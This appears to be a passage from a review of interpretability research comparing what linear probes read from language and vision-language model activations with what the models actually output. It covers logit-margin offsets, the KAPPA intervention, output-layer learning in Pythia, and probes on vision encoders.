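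For the regional data, Buckmann and colleagues kept whole areas out of training, so a readout tested on Texas counties, for example, was trained without any Texas counties. They scored both methods by rank correlation, where 1 means the estimates put all places or companies in the right order and 0 means no relation.

| Statistic | Readout | Text output |
|---|---|---|
| US counties: population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
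| US counties: unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| US counties: mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| US counties: businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| German districts: government employees per 1,000 people | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| US companies: total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| US companies: price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The readout did best on statistics that people rarely quote. For these, the model tended to write the same few numbers for many counties. On common statistics, such as population and unemployment, the model's written answers were as good as the readout's or better, and they often gave a county's exact population, which the readout did not. The readout's advantage appeared in models with 1 to 70 billion weights, averaging 16 points at both 8 and 70 billion.

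Poor prompting does not seem to explain the gap. Buckmann and colleagues also tried direct questions, step-by-step reasoning and prompts with five worked examples, but the unfinished-sentence prompt gave the most accurate text answers on average. They then compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version trained to reason at length. The reasoning model generated a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the original, and did much better on the three county statistics where the original was weakest. A readout on the original model was still more accurate than either model's text answers on most statistics.

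With 50 labelled examples, the readout was more accurate than the model's text answers on nearly every statistic. The regression can't learn the figures for thousands of other counties from so few examples, but it can learn a general rule. If the activation represents a county as rural and poor, for example, the regression can learn from its labels that such counties have more overdue mortgages. The information about the county then comes from the model, and the link to mortgages comes from training the regression.

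Buckmann and colleagues' control prompts contained only the name of the place or company, without the statistic. For US companies, a readout on activations from these prompts did as well on most statistics as one on activations from the full prompts. Because the control prompts contained no question, this success is no evidence that the model had computed an answer to one. For the regional data, naming the statistic gave better estimates, so the model's processing of the question did contribute something.

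A stricter test withholds the true values of the target statistic. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on the activations and true values for all the other statistics in a dataset, then applied it to the one left out. It usually did worse than the model's written estimates. When they added the prompts for the target statistic to the training data, with the written estimates as labels, the network beat those estimates almost every time, by 7.2 points on average.

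A network trained on the model's written estimates can be more accurate than those estimates, because some of their errors follow no pattern in the activations. With limited training, the network tends to learn the regular part of the relation between activations and estimates but not these errors.

This is better evidence for latent knowledge than the first comparison, because no one supplied a true value for the target statistic. But the network received true values of other statistics for the same counties. A county's income helps predict its overdue mortgages, so some of the improvement could come from those labels. The labels were not sufficient by themselves, since the first network also had them and usually did worse than the model's text answers. Keeping the test counties out of training altogether would show how much the labels contributed.

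## A small model that judges logic correctly and always answers yes

An argument is either valid or invalid, so a model can judge it in one word, which makes the judgement easier to trace than a recalled name or an estimated statistic. Villuri and colleagues traced it from activation to logit margin to answer in Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion weights. They asked the model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, and it answered YES every time. Half the conclusions were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

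### Foils that differ by one edit

The 30 logical structures come from *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025). Each is a deduction of 8 to 16 steps, written out for topics such as weather, education and sports.

Each corrupted conclusion, or foil, differs from the valid one by a single change in meaning. In 527 of the 600 foils, the change turns a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. In 46, it swaps in something else from the premises, and in 27 it exchanges two parts of the sentence. In an exchange, for example, the premises may imply that an application builds and a test system marks a module as tested, while in the foil the module builds and the test system marks the application as tested.

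A language model wrote these foils, so a probe might have detected that model's style. Villuri and colleagues therefore added 503 foils generated by fixed rules, such as negating the main clause or changing "some" to "all". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of these too, and reversing the order of the options in the prompt made no difference. When they negated the question, which reverses every correct answer, the model answered NO a few times, but mostly for foils, where YES was now correct. Its accuracy fell to 38%.

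The probe's AUC was at least 0.90 on every held-out structure. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classified 89.8% of the trials correctly.

A probe could achieve this even if the model had not followed any argument, because an invalid conclusion may sound less plausible. To measure this effect, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input and trained the probe again. Its AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of the signal did not depend on the premises. For negated conclusions, the AUC was still 0.933 without the premises. The best evidence that the model judges validity comes from foils that use the same words as the true conclusion but swap the roles. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, although there were just 46 such foils.

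The signal also builds up gradually across the model's layers. Probes on the first few layers score at most 0.60, and probes from layer 16 onwards score about 0.95. A baseline that measures word overlap between premises and conclusion reaches 0.759. The later layers therefore seem to compute something about validity that is hard to get from the words alone.

### From activation to margin to answer

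Villuri and colleagues found that the logit margin, which needs no training, ranks valid conclusions above foils with an AUC of 0.887. Most of what the probe finds at layer 18 therefore reaches the model's own output scores. The answers are uninformative because all 1,200 margins are positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off at zero, so the model always answers yes.

Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 6.0, 5.5 and 5.2, and three foils have margins of 4.4, 4.0 and 3.1. Every valid conclusion scores higher than every foil, so the AUC is 1. With the cut-off at 0, the model answers YES to all six and gets three right, but moving the cut-off to 4.8 makes all six answers correct. These margins have a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of about 1, so their offset is similar to Qwen3-0.6B's. In Qwen3-0.6B, however, the margins of valid conclusions and foils overlap,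 so no cut-off separates them perfectly.

The output layer might also read the activation along a poor direction. To check this, Villuri and colleagues measured how far apart valid conclusions and foils were on average, in standard deviations. In the small model, the distance was 1.72 along the model's own YES-minus-NO direction and 2.28 along the probe's. In the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, both distances were 3.74. The small model's direction therefore loses some information, but the offset hurts performance far more.

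Villuri and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare a probe with the logit margin as well as with the model's answers. Other reports of hidden knowledge look less certain by this standard. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on clinical cases written by physicians. A linear classifier on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But a detection rate, unlike an AUC, depends on a cut-off. A model that ranked every case perfectly could still detect 45% of the hazards, or none, if its cut-off for flagging a hazard was too high.

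*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between two accuracies. Its linear readout recovers the direction of a causal relation more often than the model's Yes and No probabilities do. The readout's output also has to reverse when the evidence reverses, so the readout cannot rely on wording alone. However, the model's answer still depends on which of the two words is more probable, so a general bias towards either word would widen the gap between the two accuracies.

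### Repairing the answers with one number

If the offset is the main problem, moving the cut-off should fix most of it. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cut-off τ and counted the answer as YES only when the margin exceeded τ. On held-out structures, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The best value of τ was about 2.93 whichever structure they left out.

The cut-off is a single number with no information about any particular argument, so it cannot have taught the model to judge one. Setting it at the median margin also gave 81.0%, and this requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid. In the example above, the median is 4.8.

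But the repair depends on the prompt. A cut-off fitted to one phrasing of the question gave 77–83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63–75% where the offset differed by two standard deviations. A common correction, which estimates a model's bias from a prompt filled with placeholder text, reached 55.9%.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as moving the cut-off. Accuracy rose to 81.9%, and the mean margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples reordered some of the arguments, since the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79. But most of the improvement came from centring the margins, so it doesn't show that the model learned logic from four examples.

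When the model could reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, it got 90.2% right, about the same as the probe. No cut-off on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation.

### Wording, labels and model size

Villuri and colleagues also tested 120 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and option order, using five models from three families. In the 90 combinations where the labels had a relevant meaning, as YES and NO do, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however well the margin ranked the conclusions. The margin's AUC varied much less between prompts than accuracy did.

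The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. In one of these, the 4-billion-weight model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The model had apparently swapped the meanings of the two letters, and changing the cut-off cannot correct that.

Always answering YES is not typical of language models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that five larger models, including GPT-4o, leaned towards "no", and *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" in every model it tested on yes-no questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the direction varies between models and that some current reasoning models still have an extreme lean. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) distinguishes three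 components that a lean can have: a preference for the word "yes", a preference for the option printed first, and a real tendency to approve. No two of the ten frontier models had quite the same mixture.

The offset in Qwen3-0.6B seems to arise in pretraining, not in training on human preferences, which can reward agreeable answers. Villuri and colleagues found an offset of 2.6 standard deviations in its base model, which has had no preference training. The 4-billion-weight base model had almost no offset and judged 91.4% of the trials correctly.

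| Qwen3 model size | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the higher-scoring word, YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model, with 8 billion weights, gives worse written answers than the middle one, but for a different reason. It wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses. The rise from 84.8% to 94.2% seems to come from reading the model's scores instead of its text, because the table shows that choosing the higher-scoring word without any fitted cut-off gives 94.3%. Villuri and colleagues count the rise as a success for calibration.

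The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as model size increased. The probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 trials that the 4-billion-weight model answered incorrectly. Villuri and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion weights, and all their tasks were synthetic and in English.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, the margin and the probe together suggest why. If the margin has a high AUC, the model is miscalibrated, and a new cut-off should help. If the probe has a high AUC but the margin's AUC is near 0.5, the verdict is concealed. The model computes it, but the output layer doesn't pick it up, so recovering it requires access to the activations. If both AUCs are low, the verdict is absent, or at least a linear probe can't detect it.

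To test these diagnoses, Villuri and colleagues built a task in which the proposed answer alone does not reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model must judge whether a proposed final position is correct. Each false position is the true end point of another path with the same number of moves. A probe given only the proposed position therefore scored exactly 0.500.

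Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which suggests that the model had not computed the answer. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704, so the model had computed part of the answer, but its output layer did not use all of it. The 1.7-billion-weight model was mainly miscalibrated on this task. Its accuracy was 52.5%, but its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a new cut-off raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

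The grid task is good evidence that a probe does not always find a hidden verdict when researchers look for one. It is weaker evidence that the method can identify concealment. The short paths come closest to showing concealment, but their probe AUC of 0.704 is modest, and no task produced both a strong probe and a margin at chance.

A similar analysis works for questions with more than two options. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) first measures accuracy when choosing the option with the highest logit. It then trains one linear readout on the differences between the four option logits and another on the whole activation. The first readout's improvement shows how much a better decision rule could achieve. The second readout's further improvement measures information that the option logits lack. Since both readouts learn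 from labels, comparing them gives a fairer estimate of concealment than comparing a trained probe with a model that wasn't trained on those labels.

### When the answer text reveals whether it is correct

Much of the earlier work on hidden knowledge used answers that models wrote freely. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves, a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, predicted whether the conclusion was correct at least as well as probes on the activations did. With correctness labels based on keywords, the text features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With stricter labels from two language-model judges, the figures for the 4-billion-weight model were 0.947 and 0.818. Combining the text features with the activations did not help.

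The explanation is that these models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone can see without access to the activations. The keyword labels added to the problem because they partly measured the wording of the answer. Under those labels, 15.7% of the answers were correct, while the judges accepted only 5.5%. Even before the model had written anything, four measures of a problem's difficulty predicted success better than any probe.

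Other researchers have found similarly strong baselines. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), response length often detected false answers as well as more sophisticated methods did. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that measures of output confidence beat probes in every model with more than 410 million weights. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that activations predicted correctness better than prompt features did by at most about 3 points. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for errors caused by misleading shortcuts in physics questions easily beat text features, but its lead over a fitted measure of output uncertainty was only 0.033 in AUC (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141).

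Activations do sometimes improve predictions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether answers to school mathematics problems were correct. Length and confidence features gave an AUC of 0.731, and adding activations raised it to 0.797. Activations also seemed to help on a logic task, but when the baseline accounted for question difficulty, the improvement on fresh questions shrank to 0.032, with an interval that included zero.

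Villuri and colleagues' objection applies most directly to studies that train a probe on a model's own free answers and compare it only with guessing. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) suggests that the objection may affect some facts more than others. It finds that signals of truthfulness can depend on the link between question and answer or on the generated answer alone. The second kind is more common for obscure facts that the model does not know, and for those facts, features of the text are the most obvious alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy.

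The objection applies less to *Inside-Out*. Its 40% gap comes from comparing rankings, so a constant offset cannot produce it. It has no baseline that uses only the answer text, but a wrong name is probably harder to detect from the text than an unfinished sentence. The objection hardly affects the Bank of England study, because its readout used activations from before the model wrote its estimate. Rank correlation also ignores a constant offset.

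### A rival diagnosis: knowledge and prediction in different directions

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, argue that many errors come from a mismatch of directions inside the model. They trained two linear probes on the same activations: a knowledge probe that predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe that predicts the option the model will choose. If the model used everything the knowledge probe finds, the two probes would usually agree.

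On tests of factual knowledge, the knowledge probe was hardly more accurate than the model. The gap was much larger on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and on BBQ, which tests for social bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe beat the model by 19.6 points on TruthfulQA and by 29.3 points on BBQ's questions about age.

Park and colleagues then changed the activations while the model was running. Let s_know and s_pred be the scores that the two probes give to each option, and let the columns of W be the prediction probe's weights. Their method, KAPPA, replaces the activation h with

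h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(s_know − s_pred)

This is the smallest change that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to the knowledge probe's. If the prediction probe scores two options 3 and 1, and the knowledge probe scores them 0 and 4, the prediction probe will score them 0 and 4 on the new activation. Later layers then turn the new activation into an answer. In the experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by 10 or 30, which changed the activation much more than the basic formula would.

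| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe | Qwen 2.5 7B | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ, age | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Algorithmic reasoning | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| School mathematics | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

These figures are for KAPPA applied to six layers. A simple preference for one option letter is unlikely to explain the improvement. Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats, kept the one that gave the most balanced choices, and showed each question with its options in several orders. KAPPA's directions were also 65–70° away from those that directly raise the scores of the answer symbols. Directions learned on TruthfulQA, with options numbered 1 to 4, also improved agreement with the knowledge probe by 5.7 points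 on BBQ's age questions, with options lettered A to C.

The geometry is less conclusive. The knowledge and prediction directions are 60–80° apart in the middle layers and almost perpendicular in later layers. But probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still give similar scores if the features they read vary together. Park and colleagues compared what the two probes read from the activations and found a similarity between 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, versus 0.2 or less for random directions.

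The knowledge probe was also trained on thousands of labelled prompts from the same benchmark, so it may have learned patterns specific to that benchmark. The correct answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined". Llama chose this option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38–51%. The model may have encoded the right answer without outputting it, or it may have been biased against "undetermined". Such a bias would be another offset, but balancing the letters would not remove it because it would be attached to the option's meaning instead of its letter. Park and colleagues compared KAPPA with the unmodified model, a steering vector and another decoding method. Comparing it with a readout trained on the option logits with the same labels would have better distinguished the two explanations.

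Both diagnoses may be right, but for different tasks. Both studies tested Qwen3-4B. On the logic task, the model's output direction separated valid conclusions from foils as well as the probe's direction did. On TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe scored 78.7% and the model 56.5%. Either the output layer misses more of the information inside the model on TruthfulQA, or the probe learns more from its labels there.

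It is also unclear how far such interventions extend beyond multiple choice. Without answer options, KAPPA raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%. *Detection Without Correction* found that steering along the direction of a truthfulness probe failed to produce factual answers in any of seven models. The results may differ because KAPPA moves the activation along directions that predict the model's choice, and the truthfulness probe's direction may not predict it. A linear readout can also miss a great deal. On mathematics, Qwen's knowledge probe got 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions right, but the unmodified model got 91.6% right when it could write its answer freely.

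### The output layer also has to learn

Pretraining has to produce an output layer as well as useful activations, and the two need not develop at the same speed. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. If h is the activation and w is a word's row in the output layer, the word's logit changes between two checkpoints by

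Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

A model can therefore start giving the right answer because its activations have changed, because its output layer has changed, or both.

In one test, the model must choose the right verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". At training step 512 of 143,000, a linear probe on the 6.9-billion-weight model identified whether the subject was singular or plural in 93% of cases, while the model's output layer ranked the correct verb higher in only 50%. By step 2,000, both were at 100%. Someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the model began encoding the subject's number later than it did.

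He et al. attribute the gap to a difference in direction, since the output layer does not yet read the activation along the line that separates singular from plural. But a model that preferred "is" after every subject would also score 50%. The AUC of the score difference between the two verbs would show whether this gap is partly an offset, as it was in Qwen3-0.6B.

Swapping output layers gives more direct evidence of a lag. When He and colleagues applied the output layer from step 1,000 to activations from step 256 of the 1-billion-weight model, the error in predicting the next token fell by 1.50 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But the text was in nine languages, and only 2.3% of it was English, the main language of Pythia's training data. For English, the best intermediate output layer reduced the error by just 0.05 nats.

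He and colleagues also trained small models with 31 million weights, changing only the learning rate of the output layer. Lower rates produced a larger early gap between a probe and the model's own predictions. The gap closed by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate, and by step 1,024 at both the normal rate and four times the normal rate. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. They trained only one model at each setting. The output layer also makes up a much larger share of such a small model than of a large one.

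Some gaps between the probe and the model remained at the end of Pythia's training. In sentences such as "The author that admires the senators likes", the probe identified perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the 6.9-billion-weight model ranked the right verb above the wrong one 75% of the time. On choosing the larger of two numbers, the probe scored 100% and the model 63%. But a probe on the untrained model already scored 86% on that task, probably because the probe had learned the size of each number from its training labels. The gap on that task is therefore poor evidence that Pythia had computed which number was larger.

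## Image details present in the features but missing from the answer

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Developers usually build them by joining separately trained parts, so researchers can attach a readout at each join to find where a detail of the picture stops being readable.

### Three places to put a probe

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, has three parts. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides a picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called the projection converts these vectors to the width that the language model uses. The language model then processes them as if they were tokens placed before the question. If v_1 to v_N are the encoder's vectors and P is the projection, the language model's input is

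P(v_1), …, P(v_N), question tokens

Everything the model learns about a picture passes through the encoder and then the projection. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) froze the model and trained linear probes on the output of each of the three parts, averaging the vectors over all positions. They also scored the model's written answers to multiple-choice questions.

They tested seven models on everyday objects, 15 dog breeds, 15 bird species, counting from one to four, and the position of one object relative to another (left, right, above or below). These are the accuracies, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights:

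| Task | Guessing | Probe after encoder | Probe after projection | Probe after language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (photographs) | 7 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 7 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 7 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Relative position | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

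On dog breeds, accuracy falls by 3 points across the projection and by 63 points across the language model. A larger language model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the same family, named 49.4% of the breeds correctly, while a probe after its projection scored 86.9%.

Chandhok and colleagues blame the training stage that joins the projection to the language model, in which only 0.17% of LLaVA's examples concern dog breeds. They also cite earlier work in which language models classified such fine categories well from text alone. The language model therefore probably contains information about the breeds but has not learned to connect it with the projected vectors.

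### What the probe's labels contributed

The probe was trained on about 100 labelled pictures of each breed, while LLaVA had to name the breed without any such examples. The probe could therefore have learned the breeds from its labels. To check this, Chandhok and colleagues shuffled the labels and retrained the probes, and accuracy on dog breeds fell to about 5%. This is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's control task, because labels shuffled from picture to picture follow no rule that a probe could memorise. Even a very powerful probe could only guess on new pictures.

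A better check is to use CLIP without a probe, classifying each picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a beagle". CLIP identified 84.0% of the dogs and 71.0% of the birds this way, with no labelled examples from either dataset. LLaVA uses the same kind of encoder, so most of the information about breeds was in the features before anyone trained a probe, and in a form that matched the breeds' names.

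The same comparison is less favourable for counting, where CLIP's caption matching got 49.0% of the counts right and LLaVA got 81.0%. The probe got 93.0% after training on 21,600 labelled scenes. The features contain enough information to determine the count, but much of the ability to turn that information into a number may have come from the probe's training.

A model's written answer can also be less accurate than a probe on its language model's final activations. InstructBLIP, another model in the study, named 70.0% of the everyday objects, while the probe scored 95.0%. For LLaVA the two figures are nearly equal, so its difficulty with dogs is unlikely to come from how it words its answers. However, a probe on averaged final-layer vectors can easily miss information, because these vectors serve mainly to predict the next token. The breed might still be readable in an earlier layer.

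### Relative position: an exception that may come from the probe

On relative position, LLaVA's written answers score higher than the probe on its own encoder, 63.0% to 50.2%. The gap is larger in the 13-billion-parameter version, 74.0% to 50.5%. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about position and that the language model partly compensates because about 35% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern spatial arrangement.

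Fine-tuning cannot restore details of a picture that the encoder has discarded. A text-only version of the language model scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing. The information LLaVA used to score 63.0% must therefore have come through the encoder, even though the probe failed to find it.

The probes' low accuracy has two likely causes. Averaging over patches blurs where things are, whereas the language model receives each patch separately. The probes also never received the question. In a picture of a dog to the left of a cat, the correct answer is "left" if the question asks about the dog and "right" if it asks about the cat. If either object can be the subject of the question, the picture alone reveals only whether the two are side by side or one above the other, so even a perfect probe would score 50%. Nearly all the encoder and projection probes scored close to that, so their results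 are weak evidence that the encoder's features lack spatial information.

### From a readable count to a changed answer

Probes at the joins cannot show what happens inside the language model. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined every layer of three models: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion. It used 197 pairs of pictures from VLMBias, a dataset that tests whether expectations override what a picture shows. One picture in each pair is normal, such as an ostrich with two legs, and the other is edited, so that the ostrich has three. The question is the same for both pictures, in this case "How many legs does this animal have?"

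The smallest model answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit.

Zhou and colleagues trained a probe for each of the model's 36 layers to find out whether the activations reflected the edit. Each probe was a small neural network that took the activation at the last input position and predicted a count from 1 to 9. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs from another dataset, so the probes could not have learned about three-legged ostriches from the labels. The probes' accuracy on new photographs rose sharply after layer 16.

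When the model gave the familiar count instead of the true one, the probe on at least one intermediate layer assigned the true count more than 50% probability in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-weight model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-weight model. These figures include only layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on new photographs. They are somewhat inflated because a case counts if the probe on any one of those layers passes 50%. It would help to know how often a third count, neither true nor familiar, also passed 50%.

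The next step was to test whether these internal changes go along with changes in the output. Let t be the model's logit margin for the true count over the familiar one, and let s be the same margin in the scores of a layer's probe. For each pair of pictures, Zhou and colleagues computed

u = s(edited) − s(normal)

M = t(edited) − t(normal)

If the model uses what the probe finds, pairs with a larger u should also have a larger M. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a one-standard-deviation increase in u went with an increase in M of only 0.123 when u was averaged over layers 12–23, but 0.876 when it was averaged over layers 24–35. The other two models showed the same pattern. A lasting link between u and M began 59% of the way through the layers in one and 77% in the other. This is partly expected because the last layers' activations lead directly to the output.

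### Exchanging activations between two pictures

A correlation between u and M does not prove that one causes the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a form of activation patching on the 3-billion-weight model. They ran it on the normal picture, replaced the activation at the last position of one layer with the activation from the edited picture, and let the remaining layers continue. The effect is the change in t:

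Δt = t(normal picture with exchanged activation) − t(normal picture)

| Where they exchanged the activation | Mean Δt |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| Within layer 27, after the attention step | 0.227 |
| After layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After the last layer | 0.301 |

Exchanges in the early and middle layers had little effect. At the last layer, the exchange replaces everything that determines the output, so 0.301 is the average effect of editing the picture itself. About three quarters of that effect is present after layer 27, and most of it appears during that layer's attention step. Exchanging a late activation therefore moves the output towards the true count, but the average shift is small.

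An early exchange may understate how much the model uses the count at the last position before layer 27, because it changes only that position. Every image position still holds the normal picture, and later attention steps read it again, which can dilute the effect. Within layer 27, the last position's own activation comes from the edited picture whether the exchange is made before or after the attention step. The additional 0.160 must therefore have come from other positions, which hold the picture and the question. The model seems to fetch most of what affects its answer from those positions at layer 27, while the count that a probe reads earlier at the last position has little influence.

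It is also unclear whether the true count is hidden from the output or just outweighed by a preference for the familiar count. The model's output does respond to the edit, but a strong preference could keep the answer the same. This would resemble Qwen3-0.6B's constant lean towards YES, except that the preferred answer would depend on the animal. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight model with LoRA, which raised its accuracy on the pairs they analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. This is weak evidence of elicitation, because the training pictures were altered copies of pairs from the same dataset and the model may have memorised some answers.

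Zhou and colleagues note that earlier work, including *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025), had already found that a model can retain visual detail without using it to answer. Their own study tests how often ordinary evaluations fail to detect this. They blurred the images in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines were unrecognisable. On average, between 29% and 48% of a model's answers stayed the same at every step.

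On RePOPE, one of the twelve benchmarks, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, but the answers that never changed were still 93.3% correct. Some of these answers may rest on coarse shapes or colours that survive blurring. Others don't need the picture, since the three models still scored 34–38% across the benchmarks when given only the text. High benchmark accuracy is therefore limited evidence that a model used the details in a picture.

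### When more training data reverses a negative result

Tests on 3D objects show which properties are hard to read from image features and how much the difficulty depends on the probe. Each model was given images of objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, viewed from two opposite sides. Researchers used 100 objects to train linear probes on the averaged features of frozen image encoders, and compared these with probes trained on shuffled labels.

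The probes scored well above the shuffled-label level on the number of blocks, colours and visible floors, and on whether any column exceeded a given height. Most encoders scored close to that level on the symmetry of an object's outline and on whether blocks of a colour were connected. The probes also rarely recovered a complete answer. They counted the blocks of every colour correctly for at most 3.5% of objects, although their estimates for single colours were better than chance.

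A stronger readout recovered exact colour counts for many objects, although the last result alone suggests that the encoders do not represent them. The researchers trained this readout on 800 additional objects, and it learned how much weight to give each patch. It recovered all the counts for 61.7% of the test objects from the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B, and for 65.0% from the vectors that enter the language model. The model's own answers were right for 3.0% of the objects, and people's for 93.3%.

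The information therefore reaches the language model, but it is less clear whether the model had the skill to use it. With the same blocks laid out as separate flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B got 52.4% of answers right, so it can count colours and report them in the required format. Combining two views of a solid object, where one block may hide another, is harder.

A LoRA trained on the 800 objects, with the image encoder and projection frozen, raised the model's accuracy to 68.6%. Both the LoRA and the readout learned from these objects, and the readout was still improving as the number of training objects grew from 200 to 800, so training may have taught some of the ability rather than elicited it. The new ability also did not extend to a closely related question. The fine-tuned model identified the most common colours correctly 35.0% of the time from the pictures, compared with 74.2% when it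 was given its own colour counts as text.

The researchers did not repeat the tests of symmetry and connectedness with more data, so the low scores on those properties remain inconclusive.

### Robot control with a frozen image encoder

Experiments that train everything after the encoder give better evidence that frozen features can be inadequate. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned vision-language models into robot controllers. They added one trained token to the end of the input and a small network that converts this token's final activation into robot arm movements. These additions make up less than 1% of the model. The team then trained the model on robot demonstrations, either keeping the image encoder frozen or training it too.

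The controllers were tested in two simulators. In Calvin, the score is the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five. In SimplerEnv, it is the percentage of successful attempts at four tasks, such as picking up a carrot.

| Model | Calvin: all weights trained | Calvin: encoder frozen | SimplerEnv: all weights trained | SimplerEnv: encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
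| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8 | 25.5 |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3 | 13.3 |

The number of trainable weights does not explain the drop. With its encoder frozen, the 7B model still trained 7.6 billion weights, twice as many as the whole 3B model has, yet it did much worse than the fully trained 3B model. Freezing the word embeddings instead made little difference. Higher image resolution did not help, and the gap on Calvin widened slightly in most cases.

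A linear probe can fail because it is too simple, but a language model with billions of trainable weights is unlikely to fail for that reason. The frozen features must either lack something that control requires or hold it in a form that even this much training could not turn into skill in new scenes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that features suited to answering questions in words differ from those needed for precise movement. Unlike the trained input layer in Bektursun's interface, a frozen image encoder cannot adapt to a new kind of data.

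Unfamiliar images are another possible cause, because the encoders' pretraining data included few simulated scenes. To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then turned it into a controller with its encoder frozen. Success in SimplerEnv was 27.6% without the first stage, 28.0% when that stage trained only the language model, and 45.7% when it also trained the encoder.

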